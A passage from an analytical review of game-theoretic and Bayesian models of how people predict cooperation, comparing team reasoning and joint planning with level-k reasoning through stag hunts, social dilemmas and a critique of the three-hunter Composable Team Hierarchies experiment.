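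According to Gold's *Team Reasoning*, the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning, in which a player asks "what do we want to achieve?", works out the best combination of actions for the team, and does her part in it. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), two people share an intention to travel to Boston if each intends that they both go, partly because the other intends it too, and if they openly adjust their plans to fit together. Bratman builds this from the intentions of individuals, without assuming a group that thinks. Gold and Sugden (2007) point out in *Theories of Team Agency* that Bratman's account leaves open how the members coordinate their actions, which an observer needs to know to predict what they will do. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues combine Bratman's idea of fitting plans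 together with team reasoning's calculation of the best joint action.

### The stag hunt: a right answer that depends on level 0

Unless hunters often make mistakes, a level-k model predicts that they will hunt the stag only under a suitable assumption about level 0, such as that level-0 hunters choose between the two targets with equal probability. A modeller who already knows that people hunt the stag can choose an assumption that gives this prediction, but the model was supposed to make the prediction without that knowledge.

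The two accounts also predict different choices whenever a hare is worth between 5 and 10 points. Suppose a hare is worth 6 points instead of 1. Against a partner who tosses a coin, the stag is worth 5 on average, so a level-1 hunter now takes the hare, and so does every higher level. The joint planner compares 20 points for the stag with 12 for two hares, and still sends both hunters to the stag.

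Joint planning looks too optimistic at the upper end of that range, where it implies that a hunter would turn down a sure 9 points for a half-share of 20 that depends on somebody else turning up. Many people probably wouldn't, and an observer who knows this would think the hunter less likely to choose the stag than joint planning predicts.

Team-reasoning theorists usually argue from a simpler game, Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose "high" or "low". Each player gets a large prize if both choose high, a smaller one if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Gold and Sugden report that the overwhelming majority of people choose high. They argue that perfectly rational players cannot reason their way to this choice, because each option is best only for a player who expects the other player to choose it too. A team reasoner chooses high because it is the best thing for the pair to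 do.

This is a good argument against best-response reasoning between perfectly rational players, but a weak one against level-k. If level 0 picks at random, high has the higher average payoff, so level 1 chooses it, and so does every higher level. Gold and Sugden concede that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality predict high. The stag hunt is harder for level-k because hunting hare gives a payoff whatever the partner does.

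### A dilemma that no level 0 can solve

In a social dilemma, the choice of level 0 no longer helps. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate such a dilemma with these payoffs, listing A's points first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 7, 7 | −1, 8 |
| A competes | 8, −1 | 4, 4 |

If B cooperates, A gets 8 points by competing and 7 by cooperating. If B competes, A gets 4 by competing and -1 by cooperating. Competing is better in both cases, so a level-1 player competes whatever it believes about level 0, and so do players at every higher level. The pair's total is 14 if both cooperate, 8 if both compete and 7 if only one cooperates, so the joint plan is for both to cooperate.

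Even with noisy choices, the level-k model predicts little cooperation. At β = 1, a level-1 player, who expects the other player to toss a coin, cooperates about 5% of the time. A level-2 player, who expects the other to cooperate 5% of the time, does so less than 1% of the time. Even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate does so only 27% of the time. The joint plan at the same β gives cooperation a probability of 99.7%. If players above level 0 make no mistakes, the level-k model attributes all cooperation to level-0 players, who do not think about the other player, so the share of cooperators can never exceed the share of level-0 players.

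People do cooperate, though less than the joint plan predicts. Gold and Sugden cite a review by Sally, which found that 40% to 50% of people typically cooperate when they play a dilemma of this type once, anonymously and for money. These figures record choices rather than predictions, but an observer with any experience of such games would presumably not forecast 5% or 99.7%.

Bacharach's explanation, which Gold and Sugden set out, is that the same game can look like a problem "for me" or a problem "for us". Suppose each player sees it as a problem for us with probability ω, and otherwise competes. A team reasoner who knows this compares the pair's expected total if the players who think as a team cooperate,

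14ω² + 2 × 7ω(1 − ω) + 8(1 − ω)² = 8 − 2ω + 8ω²

with the 8 points they get if everybody competes. Cooperation gives the higher total if ω is above 1/4. An observer who accepts this model should expect a player to cooperate with probability ω, and a cooperation rate of 40% to 50% is well above the threshold. But nothing in the theory fixes ω in advance. It can be set to match whatever rate an experiment finds, which is the same freedom that a level-k modeller has with the share of level-0 players.

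In Sugden's version of team reasoning, people do their part of a joint plan only if they have some assurance that the others will do theirs. A player with no reason to trust the other would therefore compete, no matter how good the joint plan's outcome would be.

### Changing the rewards instead

The obvious reply is that the payoffs in the table are wrong. People care about more than points, and a player who also values the other player's points, their own reputation or the next round may cooperate without any joint plan. Gold and Sugden attribute a strong form of this reply to the game theorist Ken Binmore. On this view, if someone knowingly cooperates, the payoffs guiding that person's behaviour cannot be those of a social dilemma, and the first job is to find the right payoffs.

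The simplest change is altruism, where each player still plans alone but wants the highest total for both. If B cooperates, the total is 14 if A cooperates and 7 if A competes. If B competes, the total is 7 if A cooperates and 8 if A competes. A should therefore cooperate only if A thinks B has more than a 1 in 8 chance of cooperating. The dilemma has become a stag hunt, and the forecast again depends on level 0. An altruist who expects the other player to choose by coin toss cooperates. But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a level 0 that ignores the other player and takes the most efficient route to its own goal, which in a dilemma tends to mean competing. An altruist who expects the other player to compete also competes, and so does every level above.

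Other changes to the rewards have the same problem. A player who competes against a cooperator ends up 9 points ahead. If each point of that lead bothers the player as much as losing more than a ninth of a point, the player would rather cooperate, but will still compete against a competitor. The same is true of reciprocity, in which people are kind to those who are kind to them. Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, explains that strong enough reciprocity can make mutual cooperation stable, but mutual competition stays stable too. All these motives make cooperation possible, but an observer still can't tell whether to expect it.

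Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, proves that in Hi-Lo, altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity all fail to rule out the outcome in which both players choose low. The players always get equal points, so dislike of inequality gives them no reason to avoid it. Altruism doesn't either, because if one player chooses low, the other does best for both by choosing low too.

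Duijf also shows that a less usual motive does work. A player with this motive gets a bonus for doing its part in a good joint action, whether or not the other player does. The bonus is a weight δ times the highest total still possible after the player's own choice. In the dilemma, the highest total is 14 after cooperating and 8 after competing, so cooperating raises the bonus by 6δ. The player gives up at most 5 points by cooperating, so with δ above 5/6 it cooperates whatever it expects of the other. Duijf proves that whenever there is a single best joint action, a player who cares only about this bonus chooses exactly as a team reasoner would.

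Experiments on choices alone therefore cannot prove that people plan jointly in such games, because a modeller can always write the joint plan into the rewards. But to compute the bonus, the modeller has to go through the pairs of actions and find the best total, which is most of the work of joint planning, even if the result is called a reward.

Reputation is a better alternative explanation because it makes its own predictions. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* describes a model in which an agent sharing out resources anticipates how others will judge it and includes that judgment in its own reward. If a player would lose more than 5 points by looking selfish, it cooperates whatever the other does. If it would lose between 1 and 5 points, it cooperates only when it expects the other to. On this account, people should cooperate less when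 nobody is watching. But 40% to 50% of people cooperate in anonymous one-off games, which suggests that reputation is not the whole explanation, although people may carry habits formed in public into the laboratory.

Repetition can also support cooperation between selfish players. Suppose A competes forever once B has competed. By competing, B gains 1 point now and loses 3 in every later round, so B does better by cooperating if the chance of another round is above 1/4. But competing in every round is also stable, so an observer still needs to know which pattern the pair will follow. On a grid, no move is labelled "cooperate", so two players who want to reward each other for cooperating must first agree on what counts as cooperating. A joint plan gives them a natural definition.

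### When several joint plans are equally good

Joint planning is also incomplete when more than one plan is best, because it doesn't settle which one to follow. In one of the grid games that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used, one player has to go around the other. Players lose a point for each move, so the one who takes the long way earns 7 and the one who waits earns 9. The total is 16 whoever makes the detour. Gold and Sugden's formal version of team reasoning gives no answer here because it requires a single best combination, and Duijf sets such cases aside.

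The forecasts diverge in a simplified version where each player chooses once between waiting and going around. In this example, the players earn 7 each if both go around and nothing if both wait. The joint plan gives each player an even chance of going around. A level-1 altruist expects the other player to toss a coin, so it compares an average total of 15 for going around with 8 for waiting, and goes around. A level-2 altruist expects the other to go around, so it waits; a level-3 altruist goes around, and so on. Two level-1 altruists will both go around, and one of the detours is wasted.

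In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, each player uses Bayes' rule after every round to infer the weight w that best explains what both players did. If A took the long way, the inferred w favours B, and A takes the long way again in the next joint plan. The same w applies in a new grid, so an observer who has watched one game can predict play in another. This mechanism rewards stubbornness, because a player who insists on the short route shifts w in its own favour.

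This is only one way to break a tie. A pair that cares about fairness might take turns, and an observer who expected them to do so would predict that B goes around next. Joint planning alone does not determine which prediction to make.

In another of the games, the players can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. The two plans are equally good for each player, so no value of w favours one over the other. The model instead adds a bonus to pairs of moves that have worked before. Until there is some history, the joint policy gives each plan a probability of one half, but each player chooses only its own moves. If they choose independently, they go in different directions half the time.

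Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, calls this loss the "cost of autonomy", the difference between what a player would earn if a single planner controlled both players and what it earns when each carries out its own part. The stag hunt has the same problem if there are two equally good stags on opposite sides. Each hunter would earn 10 points under a single planner, but hunters who pick a side independently earn 5 on average.

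An observer who forecasts A and B separately would give each a 50% chance of moving clockwise, and put the chance that both do at 25%. An observer who thinks the two have already agreed on a direction would make the same forecast for each player but put the chance that both move clockwise at 50%. Forecasts for one player at a time can't distinguish these two observers, so researchers would have to ask about both moves at once, or reveal A's move and then ask about B's.

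### Pairs of people on a grid

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested joint planning on people who played four of these grid games, two coordination games and two social dilemmas. They recruited players online and paired them at random, with about 50 pairs for each game. On each turn, both players chose at the same time whether to move to a neighbouring square or stay put. Players lost one point for each move, and if both tried to enter the same square, one was chosen at random to get in. Reaching a square of one's own colour earned ten points and ended the round, so both players could score only by arriving on the same turn. Each pair played the same game for 30 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and earned bonuses according to their points.

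The model has two modes of planning. In the cooperative mode, a player computes the joint plan and follows its own part. In the competitive mode, it plays at level 1 (higher levels gave similar results). After each round, the player uses Bayes' rule to infer which mode its partner is in, then chooses its own next mode with a simple strategy, such as copying the partner's last choice.

How much a player learns about a partner from one move depends on the game. If β = 1, and the partner is equally likely to be a joint planner or a level-1 player who expects its own partner to pick either action with equal probability, then one cooperative choice in the dilemma with the payoffs above raises the probability that the partner is a joint planner from 50% to 95%. In the two-hunter game, a step towards the stag barely changes that probability, because the level-1 player also goes for the stag 98%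 of the time.

For each round, the model forecast whether both players would reach a goal, based on what the pair had done so far. The researchers compared each pair's forecast rate of joint success with its actual rate, and did the same for two reduced versions of the model, one that always competes and one that always cooperates. The table gives the correlations across pairs.

| Game | Both modes | Competing only | Cooperating only |
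|---|---|---|---|
| First coordination game | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Second coordination game | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| First social dilemma | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Second social dilemma | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The full model did much better than either reduced version in the dilemmas, where some pairs learned to cooperate and others did not. Neither reduced version could distinguish these pairs. Always assuming a joint plan worked no better there than never assuming one, so a good model of such games has to infer whether the players are planning together. In the second coordination game, where both players gain by cooperating, the cooperative mode alone did nearly as well as the full model.

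The correlations near 0.97 are less impressive than they look, because the model forecast each round using the pair's earlier rounds. A rule that predicted a repeat of the previous round would match a pair's overall success rate to within one round in 30, since its forecasts would be the actual results shifted by one round. Its correlation would also be close to 1. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues don't report such a comparison. The contrast with the reduced versions is better evidence because it shows that neither mode is sufficient on its own, but it doesn't show that people compute joint plans when a habit would be enough.

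The experiment also recorded only choices. The model forecast what the pairs would do, but nobody asked players or onlookers to make predictions. People could coordinate very well with a partner and still expect two strangers they are watching to act alone. The reverse is also possible.

Kleiman-Weiner's thesis adds a study of onlookers, but it asked them about intentions. People watched two players, blue and yellow, in a grid version of the dilemma and rated how cooperative each one was. They saw an intention to cooperate after a single turn in which both players moved to the outer goals. They saw a move by blue towards the middle as slightly competitive, but rated blue as cooperative as yellow if blue then waited so that both could score. If the two collided in the middle, people judged both to be competitive, but blue could reverse that judgment by waiting afterwards.

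The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.9 across this game and a second one modelled on a four-way stop, where one player has to let the other pass. The model overestimated cooperation when the players at the four-way stop collided. Kleiman-Weiner suggests that people may have been judging whether the two players were acting as a coordinated group rather than whether each of them meant well.

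These ratings are evidence that people infer joint plans from very short stretches of behaviour, which would help them predict the next move. But the ratings measure inferences rather than predictions. Kleiman-Weiner also did not compare the model with alternatives in this study, so an explanation based on altruism or on a cue such as "moves out of the way" might fit the ratings equally well.

An observer of two players has to decide only whether they are planning together, but an observer of three also has to work out who is teamed with whom and whether the pair takes the third player into account. Composable Team Hierarchies, the representation that Shum and colleagues tested on the three hunters, handles this by combining joint planning within a team with best responses to everyone outside it.

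## The three-hunter experiment: level-k against inference over teams

Composable Team Hierarchies (CTH) represents who is planning with whom and what each hunter expects of the others. Shum and colleagues used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible arrangement from the hunters' moves, then predicted where each hunter would step next. They compared people's predictions with those of CTH and of a level-k model without joint planning. This is the closest there is to a direct test of the two approaches on prediction data, although the scores make the comparison look cleaner than it is.

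### Building plans from three operators

Two of the operators are best response (BR) and joint planning (JP). BR takes a game with one player and returns the policy that maximizes that player's reward. JP takes a game with several players and returns a policy for each, as if one planner controlled them all.

The remaining operator, REPLACE, turns some of the players into part of the environment. It takes a game and a policy for each player to be removed, and returns a smaller game in which those players follow their policies automatically, much as a stag runs from any hunter who comes near. A level-k model does the same when it fixes the others' policies at level k − 1, and the calculation is the same sum over the others' moves. Shum and colleagues write that sum for deterministic policies, so a replaced player who randomizes needs the general version from the section on level-k.

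BR and JP turn games into policies, and REPLACE turns policies into games, so the operators can be chained to any length. A chain must start with either level-0 policies or a joint plan for all the players, which needs no assumption about players outside the team. In the table below, G is the three-hunter game and A₀, B₀ and C₀ are the hunters' level-0 policies.

| Who is planning | Construction |
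|---|---|
| B alone, expecting level-0 play from A and C (level 1) | B₁ = BR(REPLACE(G, A₀, C₀)) |
| A alone, expecting level-1 play from B and C (level 2) | A₂ = BR(REPLACE(G, B₁, C₁)) |
| All three as one team | JP(G) |
| B and C as a pair, expecting level-0 play from A | BC = JP(REPLACE(G, A₀)) |
| A alone, expecting B and C to act as that pair | BR(REPLACE(G, BC)) |
| C alone, expecting A and B to keep to the plan for all three | BR(REPLACE(G, A's and B's parts of JP(G))) |

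Level-k is the special case that uses only BR and REPLACE. Shum and colleagues call the plan in the fifth row "cooperate to compete", because A faces two hunters who cooperate in order to compete with A. In the last row, C betrays the others by letting them carry out the common plan and choosing whatever gives C the highest payoff if they do. The chain can continue, for example with A expecting the betrayal and planning around it.

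The stag hunt does little to separate these last two plans. If all the hunters who enter the stag's square together share the 20 points equally, and B and C are about to catch a stag, A can join them and get 6.67 points or take a hare and get 1. A's best response is to join, so an onlooker sees three hunters closing in on a stag whether or not A belongs to the team. C has no reason to desert the common plan either. With a discount factor of 0.9, deserting would pay only if the stag took more than about 18 turns longer to catch than the hare. A social dilemma, where a selfish player gains by letting the others down, would separate these plans much better.

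The operators can generate an unlimited number of structures, so an observer has to restrict them somehow. Shum and colleagues suggest a maximum depth, or prior probabilities that shrink as structures get deeper. Adding players makes the problem much worse, because three hunters can be divided into teams in 5 ways, counting the case where everyone is alone, but five can be divided in 52 ways and ten in 115,975. Shum and colleagues also suggest that people narrow the possibilities with visible signs of group membership such as dress or language, which would make the inference faster and sometimes biased.

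### From moves to teams

The observer scores the hypotheses about each hunter separately, using that hunter's own moves. The calculation is the same as in the section on inverse planning, except that each hypothesis is a CTH instead of a goal. The probability of each move again comes from applying softmax choice to the values the hunter would compute under a given CTH. Shum and colleagues estimated those values with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game and runs most of the simulations on the moves that have looked best so far.

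Softmax applies only to the hunter whose moves the observer is explaining. Other players inside the structure choose their best action without error, because the paper defines BR and JP as returning exact best choices. This matters for level-k, since in the two-hunter example the higher levels switched from the hare to the stag only because the lower levels made mistakes.

The observer gave equal prior probability to all CTH of depth 1. Shum and colleagues don't list these structures, but they are most naturally read as one round of planning on top of level-0 policies. On that reading, there are four hypotheses about hunter B: B plans alone, with A, with C, or with both. The cooperate-to-compete plan in the fifth row and the betrayal in the sixth are deeper than depth 1, so the experiment tested teams and individuals but not the more elaborate plans that CTH was built to express.

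This example of the calculation uses made-up numbers. B has just stepped towards a stag that has C on its far side, and A is near the other stag.

| Hypothesis about B | Prior | Probability of the step B took | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, after a hare | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| With A, after the other stag | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| With C, after this stag | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| With both, after this stag | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

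The probability that B is planning with C is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, and the probability that B is planning with A is 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. If B is as likely to repeat the step as it was to make it the first time, the averaged forecast gives a probability of 0.75 that B steps towards this stag again.

To judge whether B and C are cooperating, an observer has to combine the probabilities for B with those for C, and Shum and colleagues don't give the formula for this. One option is to multiply them. It's also unclear what a uniform prior should mean here. Treating the four hypotheses about B as equally likely gives a starting probability of 2/4 that B is planning with C, while treating the five ways of dividing the whole group into teams as equally likely gives 2/5.

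The calculation also assumes that a hunter keeps the same plan throughout the scene. Suppose that A takes two steps towards a stag, each three times as likely if A is in a team as if A is alone, and then turns towards a hare, a move thirty times as likely if A is alone. From even odds, the probability of a team rises to 90% and then falls to 23%. Under the model, the turn is evidence that A was probably alone all along, whereas a person might think that A had been in a team and then left it. Both interpretations lead to roughly the same forecast of A's next step, but they give different answers about what A intended at the start.

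### Nine scenes, two questions

Shum and colleagues designed nine scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares. They varied the starting positions and layouts so that a rule that fit one arrangement would be less likely to work in all of them. Each scene ran for three steps, and participants watched it a few moves at a time. The 37 participants were all in the United States and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw all nine scenes.

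In the first experiment, participants rated on a slider from 0 to 100 whether A and B, B and C, and C and A were cooperating. They rated each pair at three points in each of nine scenes, which gave 81 average ratings to compare with the model. In the second experiment, which used the same scenes, participants picked the action they thought each hunter would take next. The researchers collected 53 of these judgments, which gave 216 data points, or about four per judgment. One would expect this ratio if each point is the share of people who picked one of the moves open to a hunter, since the edge of the grid sometimes rules a move out.

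The experiment collected inference data (ratings of teams) and prediction data (picks of the next move), but no choice data, because nobody played the game. For the same reason, it can't show whether the observers were good at forecasting real hunters. In *Too Many Cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues cite the study as part of their support for the claim that people cooperate in new situations by reading each other's intentions. It is decent evidence that people read intentions, but the participants were onlookers who didn't have to cooperate with anybody.

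The paper reports 37 participants for both experiments but does not specify whether they were the same people. If they were, and if they rated the teams before predicting the moves, the repeated questions about who was cooperating could have made them more likely to think in terms of teams when predicting.

### Who is with whom

Shum and colleagues scored two versions of the CTH model. One averages over all the structures, weighted by posterior probability, and the other uses only the structure that best explains the moves. They also scored the level-k model on the predictions.

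| Question to participants | Model | R | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is cooperating? (81 points) | CTH, averaged | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Who is cooperating? (81 points) | CTH, single best structure | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Where will each hunter step? (216 points) | CTH, averaged | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Where will each hunter step? (216 points) | CTH, single best structure | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Where will each hunter step? (216 points) | Level-k | 0.38 | 0.41 |

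The model did well on team ratings whether all three hunters were on the same team (two scenes), two were on the same team (three scenes) or each was on their own (four scenes). People could often work out the teams from a single move.

In two of the scenes, a hunter changes course. In one, B and C seem about to corner a stag, but C goes for a hare instead. In the other, A appears to follow B towards a stag, then turns back for a hare. In both scenes, that one move changed people's ratings and the model's.

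People and the model disagreed most clearly in a scene where B and C were working together, which people recognised while the model was still uncertain. Shum and colleagues suggest that people expect cooperation more than a uniform prior does, and raising the prior probability of cooperative structures brought the model closer to people in that scene. This is a reasonable guess, but they made the adjustment after seeing the mismatch, and they don't report how it affected the other eight scenes. A higher prior on cooperation could easily make the model worse in the four scenes where the hunters were alone.

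The remaining differences were smaller. People were mostly less sure than the model, whose ratings were closer to 0 and 1, and they changed their minds more slowly. A lower β would have made the model more cautious. β was already 1 for this task, but the researchers don't report how the fit changes with β, so it is hard to know how much of the difference a lower value could remove.

The paper reports only overall scores for the predictions. It doesn't describe any scenes where people's forecasts differed from the model's, so readers can't tell from it whether the level-k model failed on the stag hunters, the hare hunters or everyone.

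### Why averaging helped with teams and hardly with moves

A single structure puts two hunters either in the same team or in different ones, so it can produce only a rating of 0 or 1, whereas people's ratings were often in between. In the made-up example above, averaging over structures gives 0.50 for whether B is planning with A, but the single best structure, in which B is with C only, gives 0. The best structure gets the broad pattern right, so its correlation with people's ratings is only slightly lower than that of averaging (0.86 against 0.90). But its ratings are far too extreme, so its typical error is over 50% larger (0.28 against 0.18).

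Uncertainty about teams often makes no difference to the next move. In the example, B heads for the same stag whether B is with C alone or with both of the others. The forecast for that step is 0.75 when averaged over team structures and 0.90 when based on a single structure. The gap is 0.15, compared with 0.50 for the team rating.

Shum and colleagues attribute the small difference to the way they asked the question, because participants picked one move instead of stating how confident they were. That probably played a part too. If participants all believe a move is 75% likely, they may all pick it, which makes the human forecast 100%, as in the first section. The overconfident model is then off by 0.10 and the averaged model by 0.25, even though the averaged model matches participants' beliefs exactly. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the one about structures agreeing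 on the next move, but asking participants for a probability for each move would.

The experiment gives some support to the idea that people average over possible team structures when they judge teams, but almost none to the idea that they do so when they forecast moves. The in-between team ratings could also come from averaging across people who each settled on one structure, although the researchers found no systematic individual differences, which is weak evidence against this.

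### What the level-k baseline left out

Shum and colleagues describe the baseline as a level-k model that doesn't allow the JP operator. They do not give its k, its level-0 policy, or whether the model learned from observed moves. The caption to their plots refers to level-k models in the plural, but they report only one score.

*Cooperate to Compete*, by the paper's lead author, Shum, used level-1 and level-2 players in a game of tag, with level-0 players moving at random. Shum (2018), a master's thesis with almost the same title, *Cooperate to compete*, presents a model that combines individual planning programs into teams and uses them to infer collaborators and adversaries "of varying intelligence". The thesis compares the model with people in a grid game and in the Atari game Warlords. These works don't confirm how the 2019 baseline was set up, but they suggest that its level 0 probably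 also moved at random and that it may have weighed up several levels.

Level-k predictions depend on how the modeller specifies level 0, as Wang and colleagues point out. In a three-hunter version of the earlier example, each hunter is two moves from a stag that stands still. If B and C move at random, each arrives on time with probability 1/25. The stag is then worth about 0.78 points to a level-1 A, which is less than a hare. This ignores the chance that a random walker lands on a hare and ends the game. A real stag would run away, so its value would be lower still. If B and C instead each toss a coin to choose between stag and hare and walk straight there, the stag is worth 6.67 points to A, so A hunts it.

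With the random level 0, the baseline would predict that hunters chase hares even in the five scenes where people saw teams. With the coin toss, it would tend to predict stag hunting in the four scenes where people saw no teams. Either way, its predictions depend on where everyone is standing and ignore who seems to be teamed up with whom.

Learning from the moves might not have helped the level-k model. If levels 1 and 2 both hunt hares, the model can only treat a step towards the stag as error or random play, like the surprising move in the section on level-k, and doesn't predict another. If the baseline was the depth-1 CTH model without joint planning, it had only one hypothesis for each hunter, a level-1 player, so there was nothing to learn.

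In that case the gap between 0.74 and 0.38 reflects two differences. The CTH model could represent teams, and it could also choose among several explanations of a hunter's behaviour, while the baseline had only one. Testing a model that inferred which animal each hunter was after, but did not represent teams, would have separated the effects of these differences. This is the ordinary inverse planning that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested, and it can predict that B will keep heading for the stag without assuming anything about C. It might well have scored close to 0.74.

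The two models differ in the hypotheses they consider. CTH contains level-k, and both models use best responses, so the gap between them doesn't test recursive reasoning, or inverse planning against level-k. The result is good evidence that people don't forecast as though every hunter were a lone planner of the baseline's particular type, but weaker evidence that they forecast by working out joint plans.

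The paper's theoretical case against level-k is stronger than its experimental one, but it applies to a different kind of game. Shum and colleagues argue that level-k can't produce cooperation when cooperation is dominated, meaning that a selfish player does better by competing whatever the others do. Cooperation is dominated in the social dilemma in the previous section, but not in the stag hunt, where a selfish hunter who expects others to cooperate does better by cooperating too.

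### How firm the numbers are

The 216 data points are far from independent. The shares of people picking each move for a given hunter at a given moment add up to one, so a model that gets the popular move right will be roughly right about the others. A hunter's successive moves are also related, as are the moves of hunters in the same scene. Shum and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Standard formulas give the following 95% intervals for the correlations, first assuming that all 216 points are independent, and then assuming that there are only as many independent points as judgments.

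| Model | R | Interval with 216 independent points | Interval with 53 independent points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTH, averaged | 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.84 |
| Level-k | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.49 | 0.12 to 0.59 |

Even the wider intervals only just touch, so the CTH model's lead over this baseline is probably real. There may be fewer than 53 independent observations, though, since there are only nine scenes. Repeating the comparison with one scene left out at a time would show whether a couple of scenes account for most of the gap. The difference between the two CTH versions, 0.74 and 0.73, is too small to be meaningful.

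There is also no estimate of how well any model could have done, given that people disagree and that 37 people are a small sample. This ceiling is probably high. Suppose 60% of the population would pick one move, 20% another, and 10% each of two more. The shares in a random sample of 37 would typically be off by about 0.06, and a model that knew the true shares would still correlate with the sample at about 0.96. If the real judgments were anything like this, there is plenty of room to improve on the CTH model, which has an error of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.74, or about 55% of the variance in people's forecasts.

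Allowing for rounding, the level-k model did no better than a forecast that ignores the scene and gives every move the same average probability, about 25%. The RMSE of that forecast equals the standard deviation of the human answers, and the published scores limit how large that can be. A model with correlation R can't have a smaller error than the best straight-line fit would give, so the standard deviation is at most RMSE / √(1 − R²). For the averaged CTH model, this is 0.27 / √(1 − 0.74²) = 0.40. The constant forecast would therefore have had an RMSE of at most about 0.40, compared with 0.41 for the level-k model.

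Part of that poor score may come from the β of 5 that Shum and colleagues used for the predictions. A high β makes a model's forecasts more confident, which raises RMSE sharply when they are wrong. If each model's forecasts were rescaled to fit the human data as well as possible, the averaged CTH model's error would still be about 27% smaller than the level-k model's, compared with 34% in the published scores. So the choice of β doesn't explain most of the gap, at least if changing β has an effect similar to rescaling. Fitting β separately for each model on some scenes and scoring the models on the rest would have been a fairer test.

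Using a single β can also make the modelled hunters much more error-prone when they pursue a hare than when they pursue a stag. With the tag study's discount factor of 0.9, a hare three moves away is worth 0.81 points to a lone hunter who goes straight there and 0.73 to one who wastes a turn. If only one move brings the hunter closer, the hunter makes it with a probability of only about 0.33 at β = 5. Two hunters planning jointly, three moves from a stag that stands still, have 20 points between them. A wasted turn loses the team 1.6 points, so each hunter makes the right move more than 99% of the time. If the researchers used the points as stated, their model observer would predict that hare hunters often stray while stag hunters almost always move towards the stag. People presumably expect anyone who wants a hare to walk straight to it. This could have hurt the level-k model more than the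 CTH model if the baseline's hunters were mostly after hares.

### Moving together as a cue

Hunters who plan to catch a stag together have to converge on it. An observer could therefore guess which hunters are cooperating by seeing which ones move towards the same stag, without working out anybody's plan. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that all their scenes required this convergence. They propose future games in which hunters open doors for one another with buttons, or physically block each other, so that a rule based on convergence would no longer match people's judgments.

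The varied layouts help exclude simple rules, but they do less to exclude this one, because it works on any map. The two reversal scenes do not help either, because the convergence stops when a hunter who was heading for a stag turns towards a hare, and a rule that looks only at the latest moves would revise its answer just as the CTH model does. In the earlier maze studies, cue-based rules failed only in scenes that researchers had designed to separate cues from plans, such as scenes where the same movement meant something different depending on a gap in the wall.

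Shum and colleagues didn't score a convergence rule, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.90 for team ratings it could have matched. The same is true of the forecasts, where the obvious alternative is a rule that each hunter keeps heading for the animal it has been approaching. A scene could distinguish the convergence rule from joint planning if two hunters cooperated while moving away from each other, for instance because one had to go behind the stag to stop it escaping. The convergence rule would classify them as not cooperating, while a joint-planning model would predict that the hunter behind the stag holds its position until its partner arrives.

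## Other tests of whether people expect joint plans

Of these tests, a game of tag is the most similar to the three-hunter experiment and comes closest to measuring next-action prediction. In an unpublished study of 20 people, Shum used it to compare planning alone with joint planning, and the joint planner had hardly any advantage. Economists have compared level-k with team reasoning in coordination games, where the data are mostly people's choices. Wang, Wu and colleagues asked people to watch two cooks share the work in a kitchen and recorded the viewers' inferences.

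### Two chasers and one runner

In Shum's game, two players chase a third on a board of at most 4 × 4 squares. On each turn, all three simultaneously move one square or stay put. The chasers lose a point per turn and gain ten when either of them catches the runner, while the runner gains a point per turn and loses ten when caught. For each of seven positions, participants picked the next move they would make as each of the three players.

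The answers mix prediction and choice data. The question "Where would you go as player 2?" is about a person's own choice, but answering it for every player is close to predicting what each will do. Each participant also chose the moves of both chasers, and so could coordinate them as a single planner would. If anything, this should have favoured the joint model.

Both of Shum's models reward a chaser when the teammate makes the catch, and differ only in what a chaser expects the teammate to do. In the individual model, a level-1 chaser expects the teammate and the runner to move at random. In the joint model, the team works out the best pair of moves against a runner who moves at random, and each chaser plays its own move from that pair.

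Both models covered almost the whole range of people's picks. The joint model gave a little probability to some moves that people did choose, while the individual model put more weight on the move it rated most likely. This slightly favours joint planning, but a lower β would also have spread out the individual model's forecasts. Shum compared the models with people by colouring the board's squares according to how often people or the model moved there, and reported no correlation or error, so it is hard to draw a stronger conclusion.

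Changing the level mattered more than changing what the chasers expected of each other. In one position, participants playing one of the chasers split about evenly between staying, moving right and moving down. Both level-1 models strongly favoured moving right, while the level-2 models divided their forecast entirely between staying and moving down. A population with one third at level 1 and two thirds at level 2 would produce roughly the split that Shum found. Shum concluded that people reason at level 2 or 3, which fits poorly with the third of participants who moved right.

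Some participants who chose to move down explained that they didn't think the runner would be smart enough to go left. This was a good forecast, because when the same 20 people took the runner's part, only two went left.

Participants also said in interviews that they couldn't trust a teammate to reason at the same level as themselves. Shum attributes this to their having no information about the other players, and expects trust to grow once a teammate has made moves that fit the joint plan. The study couldn't test this because participants never saw anyone move. Still, a joint-planning forecast assumes that teammates count on each other to do their part, and these participants apparently did not count on a stranger who had yet to move.

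### Why tag may hide the difference

In tag, one chaser is enough to catch the runner, so a chaser who expects no useful help from the teammate still goes after the runner. Joint planning can therefore change only the chaser's route. In the stag hunt, it changes which animal a hunter goes after, because a hunter who expects partners to act randomly gives up on the stag.

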